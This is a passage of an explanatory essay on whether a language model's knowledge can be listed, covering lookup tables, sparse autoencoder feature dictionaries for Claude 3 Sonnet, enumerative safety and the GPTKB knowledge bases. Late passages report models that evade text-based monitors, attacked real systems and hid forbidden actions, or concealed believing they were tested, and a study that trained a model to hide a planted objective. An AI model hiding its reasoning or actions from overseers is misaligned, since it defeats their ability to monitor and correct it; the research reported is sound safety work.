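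DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 768 million table rows that anyone can download, which seems to give the content view a separate place to look for facts that Pythia lacked. But each row is a list of 256 numbers, not a sentence. A phrase draws on 24 rows in each of the two layers that have tables, and each row may serve several unrelated phrases. Even a perfect reading of a row would leave out how much it counts, which varies with context. Chen and colleagues followed the row that one of the hash functions selects for "a good". By a measure based on the squares of the gates, it counted 57 times as much in "key to a good holiday" as in "there is a good and clear reason". A catalogue of the table would also omit whatever the backbone stores, which seems to include the answers to most trivia questions.

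Other designs have stores that are easier to inspect. In their survey *Memory for Large Language Models*, Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count a memory as explicit if it has its own means of storage or retrieval, separate from the model's ordinary computation. They include Engram, along with PlugLM, whose memory people can edit, and ExplicitLM, whose memory banks are meant to be interpretable. A store in plain language would make the rows readable, but the rest of the network could still learn facts of its own.

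Engram helps more with looking up particular facts than with listing them all. Someone who wants to know what the model associates with "Pianoplayers" can compute its addresses, blank the rows stored there and see which answers change. With Pythia, months of work had only narrowed the search to five layers. But the addresses depend on the phrase, so a person's nickname and full name lead to different rows, and an inspector has to think of both.

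### Do ordinary models divide in the same way?

Most models have no lookup table, but some researchers believe training produces a similar division between knowledge and reasoning. Yang (2025), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, compared quick answers with slow, reasoned ones and concluded that knowledge is mainly in the lower layers and reasoning in the higher ones. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) reports that removing middle or deep layers sharply reduced scores on school mathematics problems. This fits Yang's conclusion, although a layer needed for reasoning may also store facts.

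In November 2026, Wang, Wang and colleagues looked for signs of the division in unmodified models in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*. They sorted 24 benchmarks by whether most questions require recall or reasoning, and treated the difference as one of degree. They first measured the share of Qwen2.5-7B's activations that were close to zero as it processed each question. In the early layers, this share varied between benchmarks, but much of the variation depended on how the questions ended. When the team added "Answer:" to every question, the order of the benchmarks changed considerably. Knowledge and reasoning benchmarks did not differ significantly in the early layers, with or without the added word.

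Another test did separate them. The team trained a simple classifier to predict the correct option of a multiple-choice question from the model's activations before it began to answer. In Qwen2.5-7B the classifier beat the strategy of always choosing the most common letter by these margins:

- SciQ, science facts: 69 percentage points
- BioMixQA, biomedical facts: 22
- LogiQA, logic: 18
- MathQA, mathematics: 11

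In two other models, the classifier did hardly better than that strategy on logic and mathematics. We would expect these results if a model can look up a fact while reading the question but has to work out a sum as it writes. In Qwen, though, most of the contrast comes from SciQ, and the classifier does only slightly better on biomedical facts than on logic. Wang and colleagues add that the wrong options in a mathematics question often closely resemble the right one, which could also explain the result. They didn't switch off any part of the models, so they claim only an association between the type of task and the activations.

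They also compared the scores of 16 models. Within a family, larger models improved more reliably on knowledge than on reasoning. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised reasoning scores in 14 models and knowledge scores in 9. Knowledge and reasoning can evidently improve at different rates, but this could happen even if both used the same weights.

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports switching off neurons in six models. Switching off neurons that mattered for one language task reduced performance on other language tasks by 20.4% and on tasks in other domains by less than 0.5%. The models made grammatical errors but reasoned largely as before. This is good evidence that models have specialised parts, but the specialities were language and formal, physical and social reasoning. Physical reasoning presumably needs both facts about objects and a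 way of applying them.

An ordinary model may even store the same fact separately for different kinds of question. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, used six kinds of question to follow 230 facts through the training of OLMo-3-7B, an open model. If the model had a single store, a fact it could retrieve for one kind of question should have been available for every other kind it had learned to answer. In 47.9% of the cases they could test, the fact wasn't available by the point they expected.

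They then searched four trained models for small groups of neurons and attention heads that the model needs to recall a fact in only one kind of question, and found them throughout. For countries' official languages in OLMo-2-7B, switching off the group for one kind of question reduced accuracy on those facts in that kind of question by 29–89%. Accuracy changed by at most 8% for the same facts in other kinds of question and for other facts in the same kind. So if an engineer deletes the capital of France from such a model and checks by asking for it directly, the model may still pick Paris from a list of four cities.

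## Listing the features of Claude 3 Sonnet

If a model can store a fact such as the capital of France in several places, it is hard to be sure that the model has lost it. Anyone who promises that the model will never help with something dangerous has to consider every fact it might store. Enumerative safety is appealing for this reason. It is the hope of ruling out dangerous behavior by listing everything a model represents. If nothing on a list of the model's features related to nerve gas, researchers could conclude that the model can't explain how to make it.

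To show that the model is safe, a list of its features would have to be complete, because a missing feature might be dangerous. The descriptions would have to be correct, and features that look harmless individually would have to be unable to combine into something dangerous.

In May 2024 Anthropic published millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model that its customers were using. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a method that had worked on small models would work on a much larger one. Its results give a good idea of what a complete list of the model's features would require.

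### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that learns to take a model's activations apart. Templeton and colleagues used activations from the residual stream halfway through Sonnet. For each token, the autoencoder receives these activations as a vector $x$ and has to rebuild it from a few directions out of millions. Its first layer, the encoder, computes how strongly each feature $i$ is present:

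$$f_i = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Because ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, most features can be switched off completely. The second layer, the decoder, has a direction $d_i$ for each feature. It adds these up in proportion to the features' strengths, along with a constant $b$:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i d_i$$

Training adjusts the weights of both layers to make the following loss as small as possible, on average, over a large amount of text:

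$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds to the loss in proportion to the strength of each active feature. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could rebuild the activations from any combination of features, and no single feature would have to be meaningful. The penalty means the loss is lowest when the autoencoder has one direction for each thing that comes up often, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, instead of representing the bridge with fifty others.

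Templeton and colleagues set $\lambda$, the weight of the penalty on feature activity, to 5. Suppose a feature's direction has length 1 and the activations contain the corresponding property at strength 10. The loss is $10^2 = 100$ if the feature is off and $5 \times 10 = 50$ if it activates at 10. The loss is lowest when the feature activates at 7.5, which gives $2.5^2 + 5 \times 7.5 = 43.75$. So the penalty makes feature activations too low, a known flaw called shrinkage. A property at strength 2 doesn't activate its feature at all, since the loss is 4 with the feature off and 10 with it at 2.

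The autoencoder is trained without a list of concepts to find, so the directions it produces are numbered but not labeled. People then have to work out what each one means from the texts that activate it most, or have a language model write a label.

### Three dictionaries

Researchers call the resulting set of features a dictionary. Templeton and colleagues trained three, and counted a feature as dead if it never switched on in a sample of ten million tokens:

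| Features in the dictionary | Dead | Live features, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

On an average token, fewer than 300 features were active, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The listed features therefore leave up to 35% of the variance in this one layer unexplained. Some of that may be noise, but nobody can tell by reading the feature labels.

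One of the many impressive features the researchers did find responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Chinese, Russian and Greek, and also to photographs of it, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. When the researchers fixed this feature at ten times its highest normal value, Sonnet began describing itself as the bridge. This is better evidence for the feature's label than a list of matching texts, because it shows that the feature also affects what the model writes.

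The researchers could show that when the Golden Gate Bridge feature is strongly active, the text is almost always about the bridge. It was harder to show that the feature is active whenever the text is about the bridge. A safety inspector needs to know this, because a feature that never gives a false alarm may still miss relevant text. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) tried to measure this by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet pick out the relevant passages from 160,000 snippets of text. It found that the features didn't match their labels perfectly, and that several features together may represent a broad topic. The snippets contained too few passages about the Golden Gate Bridge to test that feature.

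The entries also depend on the size of the dictionary. The smallest one has a single San Francisco feature, which splits into two more specific features in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Larger dictionaries also contain features with no counterpart in the smaller ones, such as a group about earthquakes. Nothing in the results indicates how large a dictionary would have to be to be complete.

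### The London boroughs

Templeton and colleagues tested how complete the largest dictionary was by comparing it with things Sonnet demonstrably knew. They gave the model a phrase naming one item, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five features most active on the last token. Sonnet then wrote a description of each feature, and a person judged whether any description was specific to the item.

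When asked, Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London, and it could name dozens of streets in many areas. But only about 60% of the boroughs had a feature in the largest dictionary, so anyone using that dictionary to find out which boroughs Sonnet could list would have missed the rest.

The missing entries were mostly the rare ones. The researchers looked at 100 to 200 examples each of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and counted how often each name appeared in text like that used for training. In all three dictionaries, a concept had about an even chance of having its own feature when its frequency was slightly below

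$$\frac{1}{\text{number of live features}}$$

For the largest dictionary, that is about once in 12 million tokens. The count is rough because it includes, for example, every "lead" that has nothing to do with the metal.

Suppose the name of a small coffee shop appears 1,000 times in a trillion tokens, or once in a billion. By this rule, a dictionary would need about a billion live features, 83 times as many as the largest dictionary has, to have a roughly even chance of including the shop. Templeton and colleagues expect the amount of training text to grow in proportion to the number of features. The compute needed depends on the two multiplied together, so it would be about $83 \times 83$, or nearly 7,000, times as much. If 65% of the features were dead again, the full dictionary would have almost three billion entries. This estimate applies the rule far beyond the range in which anyone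 has tested it, and a more efficient method could change the numbers a lot.

Even then, the dictionary would contain a feature for the shop but not the fact that it closes on Mondays. A fact connects two features, and the connection is in the weights. For example, a dictionary with features for the basketball player Kobe Bryant and his team, the Los Angeles Lakers, doesn't record that he played for them. A list of features is therefore less like a catalogue of facts than it looks, and researchers who want the facts have tried questioning the model instead. Better features also don't explain how a model looks a fact up, the question on which the work on Pythia stalled.

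A model can represent a concept even if the list has no feature for it. Templeton and colleagues point out that a model with features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" can represent New York City by activating both. A model could also represent a dangerous subject by combining two features that would each look harmless to an inspector reading the list.

The study doesn't establish whether the features the autoencoder finds depend on its own training text or on Sonnet's. Both were trained on much the same mixture of text, so a subject that was rare for one was rare for the other. If the autoencoder's training text matters, researchers could look for rare features by training it on more text about a chosen subject. But they would have to choose the subject first, which a complete list was supposed to make unnecessary.

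### Searching instead of reading

A person reading one label every ten seconds, forty hours a week, would take about 16 years to read the labels of 12 million features. Templeton and colleagues therefore searched the dictionaries, mostly by giving Sonnet a prompt about a subject and looking at which features became active. On the last word of "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five most active features are for the bridge itself, the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and landmarks such as Machu Picchu.

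The features a prompt activates most strongly often have more to do with punctuation or grammar than with its subject. The researchers therefore used several prompts on the same subject, kept the features that all of them activated, and removed those that a contrasting prompt also activated. For instance, they asked Sonnet how it felt and what was going on in its head, then discarded features that a question about the weather also activated. The remaining features included ones for robots, for ghosts and souls, and for artificial intelligence becoming self-aware and threatening humanity. The researchers warn against treating these features as evidence of bad intentions, since a model could use the last one to explain that it is trained to be harmless.

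Activity alone doesn't reveal which features affect the answer. For that they used attribution, which starts from two possible next tokens, A and B. If $z_A$ and $z_B$ are the scores the model gives them, the attribution of feature $i$ is

$$a_i = f_i \; d_i \cdot \nabla_x (z_A - z_B)$$

The gradient, $\nabla_x$, is the direction in the activations in which a small push would most favour A over B. The formula multiplies how strongly the feature is active by how far its own direction points along the gradient, which estimates how much the feature contributes to choosing A. This is only an estimate because it relies on large changes working like small ones. A slower method, ablation, sets the feature to zero and runs the model again to measure the effect. In the examples where the researchers tried both methods, the results had a correlation of 0.8.

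### Where Kobe Bryant played

The best example of this kind of search starts with the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". Sonnet correctly continues with "Sacramento". To get there it has to connect Bryant with a place, the place with a state and the state with its capital, though the prompt names only Bryant. The researchers compared "Sacramento" with "Albany", the model's next most likely capital among those that are a single token. The five features with the largest effect when switched off were:

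- Kobe Bryant
- California
- capitals
- Los Angeles
- the Los Angeles Lakers

The Lakers feature was the 70th most active across the prompt and the California feature was 97th, so looking at the most active features would not have found them. Three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effect, compared with eight of the ten features that attribution ranked highest.

These features might have been active because the text was about Bryant, whether or not the model needed them. As a check, the researchers asked for the biggest rival of the team Bryant played for (the Boston Celtics). The Bryant and Lakers features again had the largest effects, followed by features for rivals and enemies. The California and Los Angeles features had little effect this time, as one would hope, because the answer doesn't depend on the state.

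As with the question about Dallas, explaining this answer meant reading only the facts behind it, and the smallest of the three dictionaries was enough. But Bryant is very famous. That dictionary might have no feature for a player who appears once in a billion tokens, and the explanation would then be missing a step. So you can explain an answer without reading the whole dictionary, but the dictionary has to contain the features you need.

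Templeton and colleagues admit that they picked a favourable example. When they replaced "Albany" with a different comparison, they sometimes found features for trivia questions or geography in general. For some prompts they found no features between the input and the answer, perhaps because the important steps happened before or after the one layer they studied.

The researchers used the same method on a request for instructions for making methamphetamine, which Sonnet refuses. The feature that contributed most to the word "cannot" in the refusal responds to text about drugs, credit-card theft, violence and abuse. A feature that responds to harmful content can apparently help a model refuse to produce it.

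This is a problem for the simplest form of enumerative safety, in which an inspector checks that a model has no dangerous features. The largest dictionary contains a feature for producing biological weapons, so Sonnet would fail, as would probably any other model trained on news. Templeton and colleagues distinguish between knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying, and say that the existence of such features shouldn't change anyone's view of how dangerous a model is. They would rather ask when the features activate, for example which ones have to stay inactive for a model not to give advice about weapons. That is a more useful question, and answering it takes experiments on particular features as well as a list of them.

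### Features too rare to find

Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding all the features, even in the one layer they studied. They had no estimate of the total and no way to tell when they had reached it. They wrote that finding every feature in every layer with their method would take much more computing power than training Sonnet did. They considered this unworkable and called for far more efficient methods.

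Two months later, in the July 2024 issue of Anthropic's updates, Chris Olah, one of the team, suggested that some features might be so rare that nobody will ever find them. Claude could identify Olah, for example, but the largest dictionary was far from having a feature for him. The dictionary had features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections there. Olah guessed that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such businesses, streets and parks, so there must be at least a hundred times as many features as the team had found, and probably more.

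He compared these features to dark matter, which astronomers can't see but can detect by its effects. He thought they might be the vast majority of a network's features, and that some might exist only to reproduce a memorised piece of text. He suggested studying them indirectly, and left open whether better methods could make it possible to observe them directly.

Olah describes rare features as less important because they seldom come up. That is reasonable if the goal is to explain most of what a model does, and a defender of the algorithms-only view could say that we understand a network once we understand its common features. But for enumerative safety, the rare features are more important. Detailed instructions for making a weapon are presumably rare in the training text, so they would be among the last things to appear in a dictionary that captures common features first.

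His estimate assumes that each coffee shop has its own feature. If Sonnet represents a shop by combining a neighbourhood, a kind of business and a few other things, there may be far fewer features than he feared. A list would then be easier to finish but less useful, because the model's information about each shop would be in how the features combine.

### What became of the list

Since 2024, researchers have also questioned the entries already on such lists. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) named their paper, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard statistics picked out spots in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. Similarly, sparse autoencoders and other interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations of networks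 with random weights, which haven't learned anything. The bridge experiment is stronger evidence than a plausible label, but Méloux and colleagues report that even methods that intervene on a network can mislead in this way. They want researchers to test each explanation against specific alternatives and state how uncertain it is.

Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a guide for outsiders, describes a general loss of confidence in 2024 and 2025. Different teams mapped the same model and got different features. A feature that seemed to mean "God" might respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text. Attempts to use the maps for practical tasks such as lie detection generally did no better than simpler methods. In December 2025, the Google DeepMind team that had studied Pythia also announced that it was changing direction. In *Our Pivot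 To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explains that the team had given up trying to understand models completely and would choose problems on which it could measure progress.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata still aims for complete understanding, but he argues that extracting a list of features was a mistake because researchers who do this end up studying a second model and mostly ignoring the original. He proposes reading the network's own neurons instead. Templeton and colleagues compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons and found the features much easier to interpret, but Cammarata attributes such results to older models and weaker tools. He estimates that, besides the neurons with one main job, about 7% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have two related jobs and 2–4% remain unexplained.

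For enumerative safety, neurons have one clear advantage over dictionary features, which is that their number is fixed, so an inspector can tell when she has listed them all. But Cammarata also found that smaller image networks have coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car where a larger network has one for each kind. If language models do the same, rare things will often share a neuron with more common ones, and a complete list of neurons could still omit the coffee shop. The blogger thezvi considers the work important but doesn't think it means that interpretability will soon be solved.

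Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls sparse autoencoders a valuable tool and presents a new variant. But the company has also developed a method that produces no list of features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes training two copies of the model being studied. One learns to describe an activation in words, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from that description. If the second copy succeeds, the description must have carried much of the activation's information. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method helped to reveal cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

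A description in words can express a combination that no single feature represents, and it can state how the parts relate, which a set of active features can't. But training rewards only rebuilding the activations and doesn't directly require the text to be true or even readable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues check their findings by other methods. The descriptions also cover only the activations someone chooses to translate, so this method is selective, like the Kobe Bryant search.

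On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that its priorities had changed. It had mainly aimed to understand neural networks' mechanisms fully, by breaking the networks into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026), who had also worked on the 2024 dictionaries, writes that over the past year the team has turned to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. His first reason is that safety work already needs interpretability to explain misaligned behavior and to catch it during training and use.

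Lindsey also points to changes in the models themselves. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who monitor only what a model writes may miss more of what it does. He thinks this makes it more urgent to improve and deploy monitors that inspect the activations directly. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators trying to find out why want to know what the model was thinking when it acted. They can look for that in the activations from one incident, without needing a list of everything the model could have thought.

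## GPTKB: listing a model's facts by questioning it

A list of features doesn't contain facts, but a model will usually state facts when asked. Most tests of what language models know use questions that researchers wrote in advance, so they can't reveal anything the researchers didn't think of. In *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid this limit by taking each new question from an earlier answer. They questioned GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, and called the resulting knowledge base GPTKB. Their research group has since built two more versions from newer models.

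### Two rounds from Vannevar Bush

Hu and colleagues began with one name, Vannevar Bush, an American engineer who imagined something like hypertext in 1945. They asked the model for all the facts it could give about him as triples, each with a subject, a relation and an object, like a row of the postcard table with "plays" added in the middle. In the prompt, they suggested 50 to 100 facts or more for very popular subjects and 5 or 10 for less popular ones, because without this guidance the answers varied too little in length. They also told the model to return an empty list for a subject it had no facts about.

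GPTKB has about 40 triples on Bush from this first round, including these:

| Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|
| Vannevar Bush | birth place | Everett, Massachusetts |
| Vannevar Bush | known for | Memex |
| Vannevar Bush | notable work | *Science, the Endless Frontier* |
| Vannevar Bush | children | 3 |
| Vannevar Bush | spouse | Evelyn Bush |

The last two are wrong. Bush had two children, and his wife was Phoebe Clara Davis.

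The model then sorted the objects into names of particular things, such as Everett, and everything else, such as the number 3. Early attempts without a good filter had ended up collecting translations and other facts about words. The names went into a queue, and in the second round the model got the same question about each of them. One was *Science, the Endless Frontier*, a report that Bush wrote on science policy. Its GPTKB entry has eleven triples, including that Bush was the author, that the report came out in 1945 and that World War II influenced it. World War II is also a name, so the model got a question about it too.

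Hu and colleagues stopped this run after ten rounds. By then they had asked about 5.8 million names and received facts about 2.9 million of them.

### Merging duplicates

The answers contained many duplicates, which the team merged at the end. A program combined relations with similar names, such as "isA" and "instanceOf", cutting the number of relations from 788,000 to 567,000. Among entities, the team merged only people with the same birth date, similar names and at least 30% of their triples in common.

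GPTKB has two entries for Bush's report because only duplicate entries for people were merged. One has a comma in the title, and the other has a colon, *Science: The Endless Frontier*. The first lists the publisher as the "U.S. Government Printing Office" and the second as the "United States Government Printing Office", so a duplicate entry for a report can lead to a duplicate for its publisher.

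The opposite mistake is to treat different things as one because they share a name, like the city of Munich and the 2005 film *Munich*. Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) addressed both problems in GPTKB 2.0, described in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*. Each entity now has a number and a one-sentence description. Whenever an answer mentions a name, a model checks whether it refers to one of the most similar entities already in the database.

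In the new version, Bush influenced Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who founded the Bootstrap Institute. GPTKB's *Bootstrap Institute* entry lists the Massachusetts Institute of Technology among the candidates for a match, but the institute matched none of them and got its own entry. The program also correctly matched "Tufts University" to Tufts College, where Bush had studied. When people checked samples of these decisions, 98% of merges between identical names were correct, as were 91% of merges between different names.

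Some of the wrong merges are in GPTKB's *Vannevar Bush* entry. GPT-5.1, the model that supplied the facts, correctly named Phoebe Clara Davis as his wife, but the merging step merged her with Bush, so GPTKB 2.0 lists him as married to himself. It also merged him with Vannevar Morgan, the main character of the novel *The Fountains of Paradise*. Presumably neither error is stored in GPT-5.1. A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, made the merging decisions, so the database contains errors that don't come from the model it is supposed to describe. A wrong merge can also leave a gap, because GPT-5.1 isn't questioned about a person who has no entry of her own.

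### Three runs and their accuracy

Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *GPTKB v1.5*, describe the run between these two, which used GPT-4.1. A model judged the truth of a sample of triples from each version by comparing them with web search results:

| | First version | Version 1.5 | GPTKB 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model questioned | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 |
| Triples | 101 million | 100 million | 38.4 million |
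| Entities | 2.9 million | 6.1 million | 1.6 million |
| Time | 27 hours | 18 days | 70 days |
| Cost | $3,500 | $14,136 | $6,992 |
| Triples judged true | 31% | 75.5% | 92.8% |
| Triples judged false | 7% | 19.5% | 0.5% |
| Entities found in Wikidata | 37% | 43% | 63% |

The newest list, from GPT-5.1, is the shortest, but this doesn't mean that the model stores fewer facts than the older ones. The size of a list depends a good deal on when the questioning stops, and here the team stopped after asking about roughly a million of the 1.6 million entities.

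The rise in accuracy is probably real, but smaller than the table suggests. In the first version, most of the remaining triples (61%) were rated plausible, meaning that the search results neither confirmed nor contradicted them. For GPTKB 2.0, the judge wrote its own search queries and saw a description of each subject. *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) reports that without the descriptions, the share judged true fell to 80% and the share judged false rose to 7.7%. The paper also compares three judges, which rated 76% to 84% of triples true. The judge that used fixed search queries rated 19.9% false, while the two that wrote their own rated less than 2% false.

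The first study allows a fairer comparison because it applied one method to three models, with about 20,000 entities each. It found web support for 38% of the triples from GPT-4o-mini, 69% from Llama 3.1 70B and 78% from GPT-4o, so stronger models do seem to give more accurate answers.

Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, had models write encyclopedia articles instead of triples, again starting from Bush. For subjects that Wikipedia covers, Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims GPT-5-mini made, contradicted 1.2%, and neither supported nor contradicted the rest. The 68.4% is more than 20 points below the model's score on MMLU, a standard set of exam questions. An exam tests what its writers consider worth knowing, and a model presumably does worse on things that few people have written about.

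None of these figures measures how well the list describes the model. A false triple, such as one stating that Bush had three children, still belongs in the list if the model has stored it. To find out whether it has, you have to ask the model again and see whether its answer stays the same.

### Does the list end, and does it come out the same twice?

None of the three big runs ended by itself. To find out whether such a run ever would, *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2025) limited runs on GPT-4.1-mini to one topic at a time: ancient Babylon, the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory* or the DAX 40, an index of German shares. All 30 runs with English prompts ended. The Babylon runs took about three hours and 20 rounds, and found about 1,670 names on average.

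Other settings did worse. When the researchers asked about Babylon in ten languages, the Italian, German and French runs had not finished after four days. The Italian run kept producing variations such as "government of Elam" and "government of Elam during the Babylonian period". Two of five open models finished. Llama 4 Scout, which did not, had produced 2.5 million triples after four days, compared with about 12,000 from GPT-4.1-mini. Most of Llama 4 Scout's triples were invented, and some had little to do with Babylon, such as those about Iraq's central bank, which dates from 1947.

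This doesn't show that an unrestricted run would end, since one topic that triggers endless invention could keep it going. Giordano and Razniewski suggest a rule for runs that don't end on their own. A topic takes about 20 rounds to exhaust, so a run of $n$ rounds should have finished the topics it reached by round $n - 20$. The first two versions of GPTKB stopped after ten rounds, so by this rule they hadn't finished any topics.

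To compare repeated runs, Giordano and Razniewski divided the number of names that two lists share by the number that appear in either:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The average was 0.33 for Babylon, 0.41 for the sitcom and 0.51 for the share index. A value of one third means that two lists of equal length share half their names. These runs all used the same model, prompt and starting point, with randomness set to zero. Changing the starting point or increasing the randomness barely changed the results.

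In Giordano and Razniewski's comparison of two Babylon runs, the first run found 1,060 names that the second didn't, and only 152 of these had a close match in the second under another name. This doesn't fit very well with their conclusion that the model's knowledge comes out consistently but in varying words. Often the second run never reached an entity because it had missed the one that led there. Popular entities were more stable. The overlap was 0.51 for the most popular quarter of the Babylonian names and 0.22 for names that aren't in Wikidata. So the lists are least reliable for obscure facts, which ordinary tests leave out.

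Different models overlap even less. The three models that Saeed and Razniewski tested all started from Bush, but shared only 7.3% of the subjects they went on to write about. This figure doesn't measure how much knowledge the models share, because each might have correctly answered questions about the others' subjects if asked.

### What the list reveals

Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, counted 1.2 million individual people in version 1.5 of GPTKB, a list of facts obtained by questioning GPT-4.1. When someone asked ChatGPT how many people it knew, it answered that it didn't "know" any. The list also shows roughly when the model's knowledge ends. It contains 232 deaths dated to 2024 but hardly any from June onwards, which matches the cutoff date OpenAI gives.

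If A is married to B, then B is married to A, but in the first version of GPTKB only 8,000 of 318,000 marriage triples have a counterpart in the other direction. In version 1.5 the share is 16%. The model might just have left out the missing triples, so Ghosh and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 directly about 100 of them. It gave the right spouse 9% of the time, no answer 13% of the time and a wrong answer 78% of the time. Apparently a model can often name B as A's spouse but not A as B's.

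This is a general statement about how the model retrieves facts, and it applies to couples nobody has looked at. The researchers measured it by listing facts, without looking inside the network. Clancey discovered MYCIN's diagnostic plan in a similar way, by reading many rules together. But somebody would have to study the weights to learn why retrieval works in only one direction, because the marriage triples don't explain it.

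The list also shows which people the model tends to mention. Americans make up 31.5% of the nationalities in version 1.5 but 4.3% of the world's population, while Indians make up 3.6% of the nationalities and 18.2% of the population. English prompts may explain part of the difference, since the Babylon results changed so much with the language.

The gender counts are easier to misread, because version 1.5 gives a gender for only 22% of people, mostly where it is relevant to why they are known. It labels 1.16 people as female for each one it labels as male, which Ghosh and colleagues take as a sign that OpenAI deliberately corrected the model's gender bias. In the first version, 15,000 people were labeled female and 8,000 male, but when the team went by first names, 47% were men and 37% were women. The model seems to state gender more often for women, which would produce such a ratio even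 if most of the people it stores facts about were men. In GPTKB 2.0, men outnumber women by about two to one.

### A symbolic copy of a model

The Dresden group wants to use such lists to study models in general. *Epistemic Twins* (2026) proposes building large, readable symbolic copies of what models know. It argues that with benchmarks or mechanistic interpretability, researchers find only what they already know to look for, whereas a copy can contain things nobody expected. Hu and colleagues call GPTKB 2.0 an epistemic twin of GPT-5.1, but also describe it as an approximation.

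The prompt affects how close the approximation is. In the first version, entities tend to have about 10 triples or about 50, and both numbers appear in the prompt. Hu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o-mini about Bush 100 times. Of the 100 answers, 52 had about 21 triples each, and those 52 together contained 79 different triples. Some of the 79 paraphrase others. Even so, a single answer contained only part of what the model could produce, and the large runs included only one query per entity.

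The team therefore considers such a list a lower bound on what a model knows. In version 1.5, GPTKB's *Vannevar Bush* entry correctly names his two sons. The entry in GPTKB 2.0 doesn't mention any children, but GPT-5.1 may still store facts about them. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) call what a model produces in reply to an open request "stated knowledge". That term describes the contents of GPTKB more accurately than "what the model knows".

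Some entries in GPTKB are inventions, so it is not a strict lower bound on what the model has stored. GPT-4o-mini tended to continue series, so the first version includes characters such as "Agent 71" and "Agent 72". False claims that the model makes consistently should still be listed, because they may affect its behavior, but a name invented during questioning probably corresponds to nothing in the weights.

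Asking several times helps tell the two apart. Giordano and Razniewski recommend keeping only triples that appear in at least three of ten runs. Besides its cost, this rule has the drawback of removing rare facts. In their Babylon experiment, seven triples about the Celestial Bull, a creature from Mesopotamian myth, appeared in just two of the ten runs, so the rule would delete them whether or not the model had stored them.

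For ruling out dangerous behavior, facts missing from the list matter more than facts the model made up. Ghosh and colleagues looked for sensitive personal data in version 1.5 and found virtually none. They warn that this does not guarantee privacy and that their search differs from research that attacks a model to extract such data. An open request for facts is a mild test, and knowledge that a model has learned not to reveal would be especially likely to be missing. Instructions for making a weapon would also be hard to recognise once broken up into triples.

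Editing the twin also doesn't change how the model answers. MYCIN used its rules to reach its conclusions, so changing a rule could change its advice. If you correct Bush's wife in GPTKB, GPT-5.1 still answers as before. The entry records how the model once replied to one kind of request, and Elhelo and colleagues found that a model can use different parts of its network to recall the same fact for different kinds of question. A triple in GPTKB is therefore only moderately good evidence of what the model will do with the fact elsewhere.

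Reading all 100 million triples at five seconds each would take about 16 years without a break, so the list needs a retrieval algorithm of its own. Users can search GPTKB 2.0 in a database language called SPARQL, or they can ask a question in English, such as the team's example "What is Budapest known for?", and have another language model write the search. Either way, they are again reading selectively, and anyone with access to GPT-5.1 could ask the model the same question directly.

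The list lets users count and sort the model's facts, which they can't do with the model alone. They can find the most common kinds of entity without having any particular kind in mind, or rank all relations by how often the reverse is missing without already suspecting a problem with marriages. The list therefore partly frees users from having to think of the right question, but only for errors that occur often enough to show up in a count. A single false triple about a poisonous mushroom could go unnoticed for years.

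## An audit of a model with a hidden objective

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a test of whether people could find false beliefs hidden in a model. Anthropic planted 52 false beliefs, all on one subject, and trained the model to act on them and hide the reason. Four teams of researchers who knew none of this then tried to find out what was wrong with the model. Because Anthropic knew what it had planted, it could mark the teams' answers, which nobody can do for an ordinary model.

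### Fifty-two invented biases

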